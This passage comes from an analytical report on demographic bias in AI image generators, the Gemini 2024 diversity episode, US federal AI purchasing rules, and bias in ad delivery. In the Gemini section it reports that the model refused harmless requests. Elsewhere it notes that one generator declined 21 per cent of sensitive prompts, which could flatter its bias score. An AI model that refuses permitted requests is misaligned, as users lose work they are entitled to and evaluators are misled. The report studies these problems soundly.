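| "a human being" | 99.2% | 0.07 | 13.5% | 0.57 |
| "a person" | 63.7% | 0.95 | 1.0% | 0.08 |
| "an individual" | 92.0% | 0.40 | 10.2% | 0.48 |
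| "someone" | 27.5% | 0.85 | 0.5% | 0.05 |
| Average of the four | 70.6% | 0.57 | 6.3% | 0.29 |
| All pictures pooled | 70.6% | 0.87 | 6.3% | 0.34 |

OpenAI's own figures imply that pooling results across prompts can hide skew within individual prompts, and GPT Image 1.5 shows this on a small scale. Its entropy averages only 0.57 over the four prompts, but pooling them raises it to 0.87, which makes the model look fairly mixed. The figures differ because "a human being" produced almost nothing but men, while "someone" produced mostly women. For the Gemini model the two figures are close, since every prompt produced far more women than men.

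Pooling the two models' pictures hides even more of the imbalance. Together they produced 61.5 per cent women, an entropy of 0.96, although neither model was anywhere near balanced. Someone who saw pictures from both would see a mix of men and women, as in the earlier example of ten advertising tools whose errors partly cancel.

Both models erred in the same direction on race. The software labelled 96.9 per cent of the GPT pictures and 95.9 per cent of the Gemini pictures as white. It identified no Black people in the 1,600 Gemini pictures and 38 in the 1,600 GPT pictures. An advertiser that switched from one model to the other would change the usual sex of the people in its pictures but not their usual race.

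Balestri also measured skin tone from the pixels and sorted it into the six types of the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use. For the prompt "a person", 94 per cent of the GPT pictures fell into the two lightest types, against 28 per cent of the Gemini pictures, even though software labelled almost all the faces in both sets white. Some of that difference may be due to makeup, which the many women in the Gemini pictures often wore.

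The 97 per cent white share for GPT Image 1.5 can't be compared directly with the 67 per cent that OpenAI reported for 4o, because the two tests used different prompts and possibly different labelling software. The prompts may also have reached the models by different routes. OpenAI mentions that a chat model decided whether to call DALL·E 3, so a chat model may have reworded some prompts in OpenAI's test, whereas Balestri sent prompts through a programming interface, as a vendor would. Only a rerun of OpenAI's original test on the newer model would show whether it is worse.

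### How many wordings, and how many pictures

The difference between the results for "a human being" and "someone" is far too large to be chance, because random variation in a percentage based on 400 pictures is typically no more than 2.5 points. Smaller samples vary more, so their results need more careful interpretation.

*Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) compares four generations of Stable Diffusion, the family of models behind Lensa, using prompts about occupations. It tests five wordings per occupation, with 20 pictures per wording. The standard deviation of the male share across the five wordings, the study's measure of sensitivity to wording, rose from 9.6 points for the oldest model to 13.3 for the newest, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. The newest model was nevertheless less biased on average. The white share also rose, from 56.7 to 62.0 per cent.

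Much of that sensitivity could be noise. With only 20 pictures, the measured share varies by chance by about 11 points when the true share is 50 per cent, and by about 7 when it is 90 per cent. A model that moves closer to an even split will therefore look more sensitive to wording even if the wording has no effect. The study's figures alone can't show whether the sensitivity is real or due to chance, but several hundred pictures per wording could.

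OpenAI's 20 pictures per prompt are enough to show that many prompts produce nearly uniform results, but not to reliably distinguish a prompt that produces women 5 per cent of the time from one that never does.

Better models do not seem to have solved the problem of stereotyping. *IMPLICIT-Bench*, a test of stereotypes in generated images, compared four generators on 1,831 neutral prompts, using a vision-language model to score each picture for stereotyping from 0 to 5. All four averaged above 3. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 had the highest average stereotyping score, 3.49, but also the best record of matching the prompt, which it did in 99.6 per cent of its pictures. A model can follow a prompt exactly and still use stereotypes to fill in details the prompt leaves out.

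Google's Nano Banana 2 had the lowest stereotype score, 3.16, but returned no picture for 21.2 per cent of requests, mostly those about race, religion and professions. The score is an average of only the pictures it returned. An audit that ignores missing pictures could give a model a better score for refusing the difficult prompts, so the audit needs to report how many are missing.

### Emotion words change who appears

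An advertiser may ask an image generator for a happy customer or a worried parent, and a vendor's template may add a mood that the user never typed. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (Wei, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) tested how such words affect the faces that image generators produce. The study used eight models that anyone can download, four from Western developers and four from Chinese ones. Each model generated 1,000 photorealistic, front-facing portraits of a person with no emotion specified, then 1,000 more for each of six words: happy, sad, angry, surprised, disgusted and fearful. This produced 56,000 faces in total.

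Adding an emotion word changed the race, age and gender of the faces as well as their expression. Averaged over the eight models, "disgusted" raised the white share from 49.0 to 81.4 per cent and cut the Asian share from 26.3 to 2.1 per cent. "Angry" cut the share of faces aged 20 to 39 from 80.3 to 40.4 per cent and raised the share aged 40 to 59 from 7.5 to 53.8 per cent. The male share rose from about 58 per cent with no emotion word to 74 per cent with "sad" and 73 per cent with "fearful".

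To compare the words, Wei and colleagues used total variation distance, the share of faces that would have to move to another group to restore the neutral mix:

$$\text{TVD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

Here $p_i$ is a group's share when the prompt includes the emotion word, and $q_i$ is its share when the prompt doesn't. Averaged over gender, race and age, the distance was 0.48 for "angry" and 0.17 for "happy", the largest and smallest of the six emotion words. One of the few prompts OpenAI quotes from its test is "a happy person". If its other emotional prompts were also cheerful, the test would have left out the words most likely to change the result.

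The labelling software might misread a scowling face as older or more masculine, so Wei and colleagues asked the models for people of a stated gender, race and age under each emotion, then compared the labels with the request. The software recognised at least 97 per cent of each gender and confused Asian and white faces in at most 2 per cent of cases. Errors of that size could not produce shifts of 30 or 40 points, though the check assumes that the models drew what they were asked for. The results also held when "unhappy" replaced "sad".

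None of the eight models is from OpenAI or Google, so the size of the effect in those companies' products is unknown. A vendor can measure the effect in its own product by running the same request with and without the mood words in its template.

### Combinations and languages

OpenAI's tables report gender, race and skin tone separately. They show that 21 per cent of the people in 4o's single-person images were women and 19 per cent were Black, but not how many were Black women. That share would be about 4 per cent if the two traits were independent, but it could also be close to zero.

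Wei and colleagues counted such combinations in their neutral pictures. Young Black women made up 1.3 per cent of the faces on average, against about 5.3 per cent of the world's population by their estimate. Four of the eight models produced none. A count by race alone would have revealed the problem in those four, since Black people made up less than 1 per cent of their faces.

Only 6 of Stable Diffusion 3.5's 1,000 pictures showed young Black women. Its overall shares of young, female and Black faces implied about 23 if the traits were independent. Wan2.1, a Chinese model, produced 64, the highest count of the eight models, but its overall shares implied 93. Wei and colleagues also cite FLUX-Schnell and Qwen-Image, but their shortfalls (19 against 25, and 17 against 21) are small enough to be chance. Counting combinations of traits requires more pictures than counting each trait separately,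 because each combination is rarer than the traits in it.

The language of a prompt can matter as much as its wording. Kolors, another of the Chinese models, generated women in 46.2 per cent of pictures when the prompt was in English, but in only 0.3 per cent when Wei and colleagues gave it an equally gender-neutral prompt in Chinese. The other three Chinese models showed no such drop, so the cause is probably how Kolors handles Chinese text. A developer that tested Kolors only in English would have reported an almost even split.

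## Google's Gemini in 2024 and the dispute over the right default

A developer that knows its image model generates mostly white men can try to make the model vary the people it shows. Google did this with the Gemini chatbot's image feature, which it launched in early February 2024. Within three weeks, it had to stop Gemini from generating images of people.

MobileSyrup's *Google admits to its Gemini image generator struggles* (2024) reports that users who asked for Nazi-era German soldiers got racially diverse groups, and that pictures of the US Founding Fathers included people who were not white. Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* reported that the pictures often played down white people or left them out. As with Lensa, the examples came from users, so they can't show how often Gemini produced such pictures.

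Google paused Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people on 22 February, and a senior vice president, Prabhakar Raghavan, explained the decision the next day in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). Raghavan wrote that Gemini's users come from all over the world, and that someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to be of one ethnicity. Google had therefore tuned the feature to show a range of people, but the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. Raghavan said that someone who asks for, say, "a white veterinarian with a dog" should get exactly that, and promised to test the feature extensively before pictures of people returned.

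### How a correction becomes a default

"Tuning" can mean several things, and Google did not say exactly what it had done. One method is to train the model further on examples that pair a plain request for people with a varied set of pictures. The model learns to vary the people it shows, but it may not learn when it shouldn't. Another method is the hidden prompt rewriting described earlier.

Suppose a rewriting rule adds one of five ethnic groups, chosen at random, to every request for a person. It works well for "someone walking a dog". For "a German soldier in 1943", the chance that four pictures in a row show a white man's ethnicity is

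$$\left(\tfrac{1}{5}\right)^4 = 0.0016$$

The rule fails because it checks only whether the user typed a racial term. The soldier prompt doesn't include one, but most people would infer race from the date and the army, so the prompt isn't really underspecified. The rule can't distinguish it from a prompt that does leave race open.

Users see neither the rule nor the added word, so to them a correction of this kind is another default, and every product built on the corrected system inherits it. Google built Gemini's feature on the Imagen 2 model, and Raghavan stressed that the app was separate from the company's underlying models. If the correction was made in the app, a test of Imagen 2 alone would have missed the fault.

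Rewriting prompts produces text that a company could disclose to its customers, whereas further training only changes numbers inside the model. Customers would have to test the pictures to find out what that training had done.

### A test for misplaced variety

OpenAI added a test for such errors to its March 2025 release tests of 4o image generation. The test used prompts whose results should not vary, such as "The founding fathers" and "A stereotypical Indian person". An automated process checked how often the people in the pictures had the expected attributes. DALL·E 3 scored 92 per cent and 4o scored 97 per cent. OpenAI considered the test saturated, meaning 4o had little room left to improve.

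A score of 97 per cent still allows a fair number of visible mistakes. If the errors were spread evenly, a user who asked for four pictures would get at least one wrong picture about 11 per cent of the time with 4o and 28 per cent with DALL·E 3. The errors more likely cluster in a few prompts, but OpenAI published neither the prompts nor the answers it expected.

The score also means little without the tests of variety in the previous section, because a model that drew only white men would score perfectly on the Founding Fathers. 4o did better than DALL·E 3 on those tests. So it varied people more where the prompt left their appearance open and less where it didn't, which suggests that variety doesn't have to bring mistakes like Gemini's. An audit needs both sets of prompts to find this out. OpenAI's September 2026 card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 also leaves out the test for misplaced variety.

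### Which benchmark distribution?

How skewed a default looks depends on the benchmark, and people disagree about which to use. Four answers are common.

Supporters of equal shares want each group to appear equally often, such as half women and half men, whatever the real figures are. Smith and colleagues call this demographic parity. One argument for it is that pictures affect what people think is possible. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (Mucher, Pham and colleagues, 2026) opens with the example of a third-grade pupil who asks for a picture of a lawyer six times and sees a white man each time. A school might reasonably prefer pictures that show a more equal future to ones that accurately reflect the present.

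Supporters of proportional shares want the pictures to match the makeup of a population or an occupation, because they think a model should not misrepresent the world. Few models come close to this. Smith and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Naik and Nushi in which only 8 of 43 occupations fell within 5 per cent of the US workforce figures. Critics object that an accurate picture of a profession also reproduces the effects of whatever kept people out of it.

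Google said it had failed to meet the standard of fidelity to context, under which a request that names a time, place or culture should return people who fit it. Those who put user control first think the person asking should decide. OpenAI points to users' personalisation settings and their freedom to state attributes in the prompt, and says its figures don't imply that any single balance is "correct". It expects the model to follow a stated attribute even when the result is historically wrong. It eventually wants results for open prompts to reflect the user's location, which would be a local version of proportional shares.

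These standards conflict less often than the public argument suggests. Almost everyone would let historical context decide how a model depicts the Founding Fathers, and let the user's wording decide how it depicts "a female doctor". The dispute is about prompts such as "a doctor" or "a lawyer", where neither context nor wording settles who should appear. For these prompts, the choice of standard makes a large difference. About 5 per cent of US lawyers are Black, according to figures cited by Mucher and colleagues. If a model generates 100 lawyers and 5 are Black, the result matches the profession. It is also about 8 percentage points below the Black share of the US population, and 20 points below the 25 per cent that an equal split between white, Black, Asian and Hispanic people would give.

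User control doesn't settle such cases either, because it works only for users who notice the default. It also gives no say to people who only see the picture, such as the applicants looking at the hospital group's advertisement.

### The training data as a benchmark

Some researchers compare a model's output with its training data to find out whether the model exaggerates what it learned. Smith and colleagues give an example from Seshadri and colleagues (2024), in which the prompt "engineer" produced about 10 per cent women, although women made up 25 per cent of the engineers in the training set.

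Seshadri and colleagues, who studied Stable Diffusion, also found that most of this apparent amplification disappeared once they compared like with like. Captions in the training data often state a person's sex, while test prompts leave it out. Suppose the training set has 750 male engineers, all captioned "engineer", and 250 female engineers, of whom 170 have the caption "female engineer" (invented figures). The plain word "engineer" then goes with 750 men and 80 women:

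$$\frac{80}{830} \approx 0.096$$

A model that copied those captions would draw about 10 per cent women without exaggerating anything. The comparison with 25 per cent used the wrong part of the data.

The finding has not displaced the older account. Smith and colleagues' 2026 survey still attributes bias in image models largely to amplification, and cites this same work among its support. The cause matters to a developer trying to fix the bias, because better captions might help with one cause and not the other, but a customer who types "an engineer" is just as likely to get a picture of a man whichever the cause.

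### The US order on federal purchasing

The White House later used the Gemini pictures to argue for federal policy. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order of 23 July 2025, criticizes a "major AI model" for changing the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings, but doesn't name Gemini. The order and Google describe much the same choice in different terms. The order attributes the changes to training that put diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) ahead of accuracy, while Google attributed them to tuning that was applied too broadly.

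The order requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires truthful answers to factual questions and includes historical accuracy among its priorities. "Ideological neutrality" bars developers from intentionally encoding partisan or ideological judgments in a model's outputs, unless the user has asked for them or can readily see them. A company can comply with the neutrality principle by disclosing its system prompt, specifications or evaluations.

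The order's definition of DEI includes "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs". A hidden instruction to vary the people in pictures would probably qualify. A model that draws almost only white people because of its training data would not obviously breach the neutrality principle, since nobody encoded that default on purpose. The order is therefore stricter about corrections than about the skews they are meant to correct, although a developer that disclosed its correction might still comply.

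The order's examples include pictures, but its rules apply only to language models. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), the White House budget office's guidance to agencies, says that agencies buying image tools should follow it "where practicable" when deciding which documents to request. Image tools and language models can also overlap, since OpenAI built 4o's image generation into a language model.

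For every language model, agencies must request an acceptable use policy, a model, system or data card, resources for users, and a way to report outputs that violate the principles. Agencies that want more can also ask for system prompts, the methods and results of bias evaluations, and details of any filters, instructions or further training that a vendor has added to someone else's model. Customers usually can't see these additions, but agencies aren't required to ask about them. Vought concedes that companies further from the original developer generally have less to disclose. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, criticises the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

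Agencies have since gone different ways:

- The Department of Energy made the guidance part of its own purchasing procedures in May 2026, through the Department of Energy's *Acquisition Letter No. AL-2026-05* (2026).
- The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for much of the government, softened its terms. Companies had objected to the phrase "unbiased AI principles" in a draft, as Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reported. The final clause mostly drops it, along with the ban on ideological judgments, and asks for "reasonable efforts" towards factual answers, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026).
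- The Pentagon kept the principles. Its memo of 20 October 2026 calls compliance mandatory and supplies contract templates, as Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reported.

The law firm Covington confirms that the GSA's clause took effect on 19 October 2026. A formal rulemaking is still to come, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley Rein. Under the clause, the government may run its own automated tests for bias, and contractors have seven days to report any change that materially increases it. The budget office's guidance expires on 11 December 2027 unless its director extends it. Neither the guidance nor the order defines what share of women or Black people in a set of pictures would count as neutral.

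### The University of Virginia audit

Mucher and colleagues at the University of Virginia designed an audit for public buyers facing this question. The audit, published in November 2026, borrows a technique from US discrimination law, where courts accept neutral facts that correlate with race as evidence. For example, how an employer treats "ethnic" names or how a lender treats certain neighbourhoods can count against them even when nobody mentioned race.

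The audit used three such proxies: occupations, places and surnames. A prompt might ask for "a person from Baltimore" or "a person with the last name Charles", in the style of a plain identity photograph. The researchers ran 50 prompts for each proxy 100 times on each of three models, producing 45,000 pictures. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the apparent race of each person, and the researchers compared each race's share with US census data for that job, place or name.

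Their main measure was total variation distance, as in the study of emotion words, but measured from the census:

| | Flux Schnell | Imagen 4 Fast | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 0.299 | 0.325 | 0.412 |
| Occupations | 0.330 | 0.313 | 0.420 |
| Surnames | 0.302 | 0.299 | 0.523 |
| All prompts | 0.310 | 0.312 | 0.452 |
| Average lightness of faces labelled Black (0 to 100) | 48.0 | 50.1 | 31.5 |

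With 100 pictures per prompt, even a model that matched the US population perfectly would show a distance of roughly 0.06 by chance. The gaps are therefore real, but the difference between Flux Schnell and Imagen 4 Fast is negligible.

All three models drew too few Black people. Imagen 4 Fast, a Google model, was the most extreme. Only 172 of its pictures, about 1 per cent, were labelled Black, although the prompts included places and surnames with Black shares above 40 per cent. Its Black share was below the census figure on every prompt where that figure was above 5 per cent. On occupations, it over-represented white people by 20 per cent. These results and those for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image in the previous section suggest that Google's newer models err in the opposite direction from Gemini in February 2024, at least on these plain prompts.

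Stable Diffusion's images differed most from the census, partly because they showed many Asian people, including as chief executives and actors. They also had the darkest and most varied skin tones. A buyer who ranked the models only by their distance from the census would put Stable Diffusion last without learning either of these facts.

The averages also hide large differences between prompts. For surnames closely tied to a national origin, such as Schmidt, Chen and Kim, all three models were within 0.1 of the census. They did much worse on surnames like Charles, which many Black Americans have but which aren't tied to one country.

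The researchers also measured how similar the faces in each group were, using software that converts each face into a list of numbers and compares the lists. In all three models, darker-skinned faces resembled one another more than lighter-skinned faces did. In Imagen 4 Fast, the average similarity was 0.405 for the darkest band and 0.183 for the next, though only 40 pictures were in the darkest band. A model could therefore match the census on race and still give its Black users a narrower choice of faces.

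The labelling is least reliable for Hispanic people. On 300 pictures, two human raters agreed with each other at 0.786 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and with Gemini at 0.715 on average. For the Hispanic label, agreement among all three fell to 0.463. In 92 per cent of the disagreements over that label, the alternative was white or Asian, so they can hardly explain the shortage of Black people. Mucher and colleagues also based their prompts on jobs, places and names where each racial group is most common, so the averages don't describe ordinary requests.

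### Can an audit report gaps without setting a target?

Mucher and colleagues publish the gaps but, for legal reasons, decline to say how large a gap is acceptable. In its 2023 decision against race-conscious admissions at Harvard, the Supreme Court called racial balancing "patently unconstitutional". A public body that required an AI company to meet demographic targets might also be compelling speech, which the Constitution permits only under strict conditions. Courts have been more accepting of requirements to disclose facts. In 2024 a federal appeals court objected to a California law that made companies assess whether their content might harm children, while in 2025 a federal court in Texas declined to block a requirement that platforms describe how their algorithms work. Mucher and colleagues argue that an audit that only reports measurements resembles the Texas disclosures.

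The argument about speech seems stronger, though it relies on a single court's refusal to block a rule. The argument about racial balancing is hard to reconcile with how the researchers defend their audit, which labels every picture by race. They say the Constitution restricts classifying people in order to hand out benefits or burdens. Generated faces are not people and receive nothing. But if that makes it lawful to count them by race, it also weakens the claim that balancing them would be the kind of balancing the Court condemned in the Harvard case, which was about university admissions.

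The measurement also depends on a choice of target. Mucher and colleagues acknowledge that their single score, which measures distance from the US census, assumes the census is the distribution one wants. They also note that Asian people would be much more common in a global benchmark, which would be more like Stable Diffusion's output. The model that did worst in the table might do best when compared with the world's population. A school district that bought the model with the lowest score would be using the US census as its target, even if nobody had written that down.

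A district that only chooses between finished products probably doesn't compel anyone to say anything, so the legal risk is greater if it writes a required share for each group into the contract. An auditor can make the choice of target more open by publishing each group's share of the pictures for every prompt before calculating how far those shares are from any target. One district could then compare the same 100 pictures with its local population, and another could compare them with an equal split.

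## Advertising tools that generate the picture and the text

A generated picture can affect who sees an advertisement. Google and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, let businesses generate pictures in the same software they use to buy advertising. Meta's software then chooses an audience for each advertisement, based partly on the picture. A skew in the generator can therefore add to a skew in this second step, known as ad delivery.

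### What the tools suggest and what advertisers control

In Google Ads, an advertiser can type a prompt, upload product photographs or supply up to five pictures as style references. According to Google's help page, the company may also suggest generated images the advertiser didn't request, based on the campaign's text or the web page the advertisement links to. If a clinic's page mentions "our doctors" without describing them, the page then serves as a prompt that leaves their appearance unspecified.

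The advertiser decides which images to use, and Google says that advertisers "always have control over the output by using prompts". But an account must have run advertisements for at least 30 days before it can use prompts. Newer accounts may still get automatic suggestions, which the advertiser can turn down but can't improve by writing a better prompt. The only people the tool generates are adults, and Google designed it not to suggest images automatically for sensitive subjects such as political or pharmaceutical advertising.

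Meta's help page mainly covers labelling. If a picture made with Meta's own tools includes a photorealistic generated person, an "AI info" label appears beside the word "Sponsored". For other pictures generated with those tools, the label is in a menu. Meta doesn't label pictures made with other companies' tools, so a researcher who collected labelled advertisements to see who appears in them would miss advertisements that use those pictures.

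Neither help page names the image model, reports a test for demographic bias or gives the number of advertisers using the tools. Google describes its training data as "high-quality" and "diverse" and lists fairness among its principles, but an advertiser can't use either statement to check the tool's defaults for bias. The published evidence on bias comes from tests of other models.

### Who appears in generated advertisements

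Aghazadeh and Kovashka (2025), in *The Face of Persuasion*, compared a collection of real advertisements with new ones from three image models: DALL·E 3, FLUX and AuraFlow. They reduced each real advertisement to a message, such as "I should use this deodorant because it is as fresh as mint", and gave the models that message as a prompt. For AuraFlow they also tried a second method, in which the language model Llama 3 first expanded the message into a detailed description. Face-analysis software then labelled the people in the pictures:

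| | Men | White | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real advertisements | 64% | 73% | 13% |
| FLUX | 59% | 56% | 10% |
| DALL·E 3 | 75% | 60% | 2% |
| AuraFlow | 84% | 70% | 8% |
| AuraFlow with prompts expanded by Llama 3 | 62% | 43% | 18% |

All four generated sets had a smaller share of white people than the real advertisements, but three also had a smaller share of Black people. The last two rows come from the same image model, and expanding the prompt cut the share of men by 22 percentage points and more than doubled the share of Black people.

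Aghazadeh and Kovashka also break the results down by topic, but those figures are much less reliable. The share of men in DALL·E 3's images was 0 per cent for three topics and 100 per cent for a fourth, which suggests that the software found only a few faces for each.

### Products and slogans aimed at a group

Pictures can contain stereotypes even when they show no people. In *When Cars Have Stereotypes*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025) audited pictures of objects using SODA (Stereotyped Object Diagnostic Audit). They prompted five models for pictures of eight everyday objects, first with no buyer mentioned and then for each of nine groups, as in "car for women". They generated 20 pictures per prompt, for a total of 8,000. The group prompts state the buyer but leave the colour and style open, so those details are the models' defaults.

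The audit used GPT-4o to record features such as colour and shape, then measured how far each group's pictures differed from those with no stated buyer. On a scale where 0 means the same mix of features and 1 means no overlap, the distance was smallest for middle-aged (0.222) and white buyers (0.234) and largest for elderly buyers (0.302) and women (0.295). The models' "neutral" product therefore looks most like the one they draw for middle-aged or white people, though the differences between groups are modest.

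FLUX.2 Pro drew all 20 laptops for women in rose gold, and GPT Image 1 drew all 20 teddy bears for Black people in chocolate brown. When asked for a "cup for women", Imagen 4 and FLUX.2 Pro drew menstrual cups.

Choi and colleagues count 852 cases in which all 20 pictures matched, which they describe as 26.6 per cent of the combinations of object, model and group. But five models, eight objects and ten prompts make only 400 combinations. The percentage works if each of the eight features recorded for every object counts separately:

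$$\frac{852}{5 \times 8 \times 10 \times 8} \approx 0.266$$

Two of those features are whether the product has text on it and whether the background does. Twenty laptops with no text in the background would count as a uniform result without being a stereotype, so the share of stereotyped cases is probably lower than 26.6 per cent.

The audit then tried to correct the pictures by adding "avoiding stereotypical styles" to the prompt. It used three models and two objects, cars and sofas, chosen because they had shown large differences between groups:

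| Model | Change in difference between groups | Change in uniformity within groups |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2 Pro | −34.7% | −5.5% |
| GPT Image 1 | −32.8% | +9.9% |
| Qwen-Image | −24.6% | +19.3% |

The groups' pictures became more alike in all three models. In GPT Image 1 this happened partly because the cars for men and for women converged on one design, so the model replaced two stereotypes with a single new default. FLUX.2 Pro improved on both measures, and the average rise in uniformity was not statistically significant, so the trade-off depends on the model. Adding "with a wide range of styles" instead reduced the differences between groups by 11.6 per cent. But changing "for" to "designed for" reduced them by 10.6 per cent, so the request for variety may have had very little effect.

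An advertiser could trigger these styles without typing a prompt. If an advertising tool builds a picture from a shop's page that contains the phrase "laptops for women", it may pass that phrase to the model as an instruction.

The evidence on slogans is weaker. In *Towards Equitable AI*, Yilmaz and Ashqar (2025) had ChatGPT write 1,700 slogans for a savings product, 100 for each of 16 groups and 100 for "any individual". They counted words in four categories, including empowerment and finance, and reported that slogans for women scored 14 per cent on empowerment, compared with 3.5 per cent for men.

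The published figures are hard to believe as word counts. Women score four times as high as men in all four categories, the three age groups are always in the ratio 5:3:2, and the three income groups are always in the ratio 6:3:1. Real counts of different kinds of words would hardly fit such exact ratios, so an error in the calculation seems likely. The paper also contradicts itself. Women have the higher score for financial words in its table, but according to its discussion of the graphs, men were associated with them more often. ChatGPT may well write differently for women and men, but this study doesn't establish how.

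### Models that choose between advertisements

A business that generates several versions of an advertisement may ask another model to pick one. Aghazadeh and Kovashka tested how models make this choice, using sets of advertisements meant to differ only in the race or sex of the main person. They showed the versions two at a time to three vision-language models and asked which was more persuasive.

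With six racial groups, a neutral judge would choose each about 16.7 per cent of the time. GPT-4o chose the white person in 27.4 per cent of cases, and no other group exceeded 15.7 per cent. The other two judges also chose white people most often, Qwen-VL in 22.0 per cent of cases and InternVL in 18.5 per cent. The advantage disappeared when language models judged written descriptions instead of pictures, which suggests that something in the images caused it. The cause might not be race alone, because the researchers changed each person's race with an image model, and such edits can alter more than the user requests, as the audit of portrait editors found.

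GPT-4o, acting as judge, chose the woman in 55 per cent of cases and the man in 33 per cent, while Qwen-VL chose the man in 60 per cent. A vendor that replaced one judge with the other could therefore change who appears in its customers' advertisements without altering the image generator. The experiment included no human buyers, so it can't show which version would have sold more.

Search advertising uses models for a different choice, namely whether an advertisement suits what someone has typed. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Investigation of Bias in Large Language Models for Advertising Relevance*, tested two such models at Microsoft. One was GPT-4o, which rated each match good, fair or bad. The other was Qwen-7B, a smaller model tuned on 700,000 examples, which gave a probability that the advertisement was relevant. The researchers kept the advertisement fixed and changed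 only the group named in the search. The tuned model gave these scores:

| Group named in the search | Engineering jobs | Nursing jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Females | 0.270 | 0.871 |
| Women | 0.369 | 0.862 |
| Males | 0.867 | 0.246 |

GPT-4o showed the same pattern over ten runs. It rated the engineering advertisement "bad" seven times for females and never for males, and the nursing advertisement "bad" ten times for males and never for females. It rated an advertisement for loans of up to $100,000 "good" all ten times for males but "fair" for females. The tuned model, by contrast, scored this advertisement slightly higher for females.

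The results for race are less consistent. For engineering jobs, the tuned model scored searches naming Black people lower than those naming white people (0.398 against 0.581), but GPT-4o rated the searches naming Black people slightly better. Wording can change the score by more than that difference. The tuned model scored the engineering advertisement 0.373 for "young adults" and 0.893 for "people aged 22 to 35", though the two phrases describe much the same people. The result for sex is firmer because it held for both "females" and "women" and reversed between engineering and nursing.

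Wang and colleagues chose the GPT-4o cases for their large differences, and altered the counts and shifted the tuned model's scores for confidentiality. They also wrote the searches themselves, since few people state their sex or race when looking for work. The study therefore shows that the models have these associations, but it does not measure how many job seekers miss an advertisement because of them. Its remedies, such as hiding company names, address favouritism towards well-known advertisers but not demographic bias, which the researchers leave for later work.

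### How the pictured person changes the audience

On Facebook, advertisements compete in an automatic auction each time a user has space for one. Kaplan, Gerzon and colleagues (2022), in *Measurement and Analysis of Implied Identity in Ad Delivery Optimization*, give the formula for an advertisement's score:

$$\text{total value} = \text{advertiser bid} \times \text{estimated action rate} + \text{ad quality}$$

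The estimated action rate is the predicted probability that a user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click. If the software predicts that Black users are more likely to click on a picture of a Black person, an advertisement with such a picture will win more auctions for Black users, even though the advertiser never mentioned race.

Facebook reports the age and sex of an advertisement's audience but not their race, so Kaplan and colleagues inferred race from each viewer's state. They used voter records from Florida and North Carolina, which list each voter's race, to aim two copies of each advertisement. One copy went to white voters in Florida and Black voters in North Carolina, and the other to Black voters in Florida and white voters in North Carolina. Facebook reported which state each viewer was in, so the researchers could infer the viewer's race from the state and the copy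 shown.

The first experiment ran Facebook ads with 100 stock photographs of people, varied by race, sex and age, and kept the text, budget and timing the same. The audience was 73.8 per cent Black when the picture showed a Black person and 56.3 per cent Black when it showed a white person. Groups differ in how much they use Facebook and how much advertisers pay to reach them, so neither figure has to be near 50 per cent, but the 17.5-point difference between them is due to the picture.

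Viewers and the people pictured did not match by sex in the same way. Men made up 57 per cent of the audience for pictures of teenage women, and women made up most of the audience for pictures of children.

Stock photographs also differ in clothing, lighting and expression. To rule out these differences as the cause, the researchers generated faces with StyleGAN 2, an early image model, and changed the race, sex or age of the same face while keeping the rest largely fixed. Among users under 45, a Black face raised the Black share of the audience by 23 percentage points, close to the 25 points with stock photographs in the same age range.

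The last experiment put the generated faces into advertisements for 11 real kinds of job, from lawyer to taxi driver. The pictured person's race still affected the racial makeup of the audience, but less than before. For a lumber job, the audience was 55 per cent Black when the picture showed a Black man and 28 per cent Black when it showed a white man. The average effect was 14.1 percentage points for one sex and less for the other (the paper is inconsistent about which). The pictured person's sex had no significant effect on the sex of the audience.

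These figures give a rough idea of how much a generator's default could matter. Suppose one tool never draws Black people and another draws them 13 per cent of the time, about their share of the US population. If each picture of a Black person raises the Black share of the audience by 14 points, the average difference between the tools' audiences is

$$0.13 \times 14 \approx 1.8 \text{ points}$$

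That effect is small across thousands of advertisers, but an employer that runs a whole campaign with one picture gets either none of it or all 14 points.

### What has changed since 2022

Kaplan and colleagues ran the job advertisements in May 2022. The next month, Meta settled a US housing discrimination case and agreed to build a system that would make the audience for housing advertisements more closely match the people eligible to see them. Meta said it planned to do the same for jobs and credit. The 2022 figures may therefore overstate the effect in those categories today.

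Meta has also taken over more of the choice of audience. El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues explain in *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?* that its Advantage+ audience system treats the advertiser's preferred age or sex as a suggestion. An advertiser who notices a skew therefore has less power to correct it.

Their 2026 study found that generated text can also shift the audience. Three language models wrote advertisements for a travel article, tailored to women, men, people aged 18 to 24 or people aged 55 and over. The researchers selected the best versions and ran each with the same generic picture in 30 identical batches, open to users of any age or sex in the United Kingdom.

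With no text, 62.7 per cent of the people reached were men. Text in a style meant for women lowered that to 54.4 per cent, and text in a style meant for men raised it to 64.2 per cent. The share of men therefore differed by about 10 points between two texts about the same article, although the advertiser had set no target.

Tailoring the text to older people sometimes reduced their share of the audience. They made up 14.1 per cent when there was no text, but about 8 per cent when the text addressed them in a suitable style or added themes such as nostalgia. Text that only stressed relevant parts of the article left their share almost unchanged. A business that asks a model to write for older customers could therefore reach fewer of them, and would not be able to tell by reading the text.

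### Testing a default from prompt to audience

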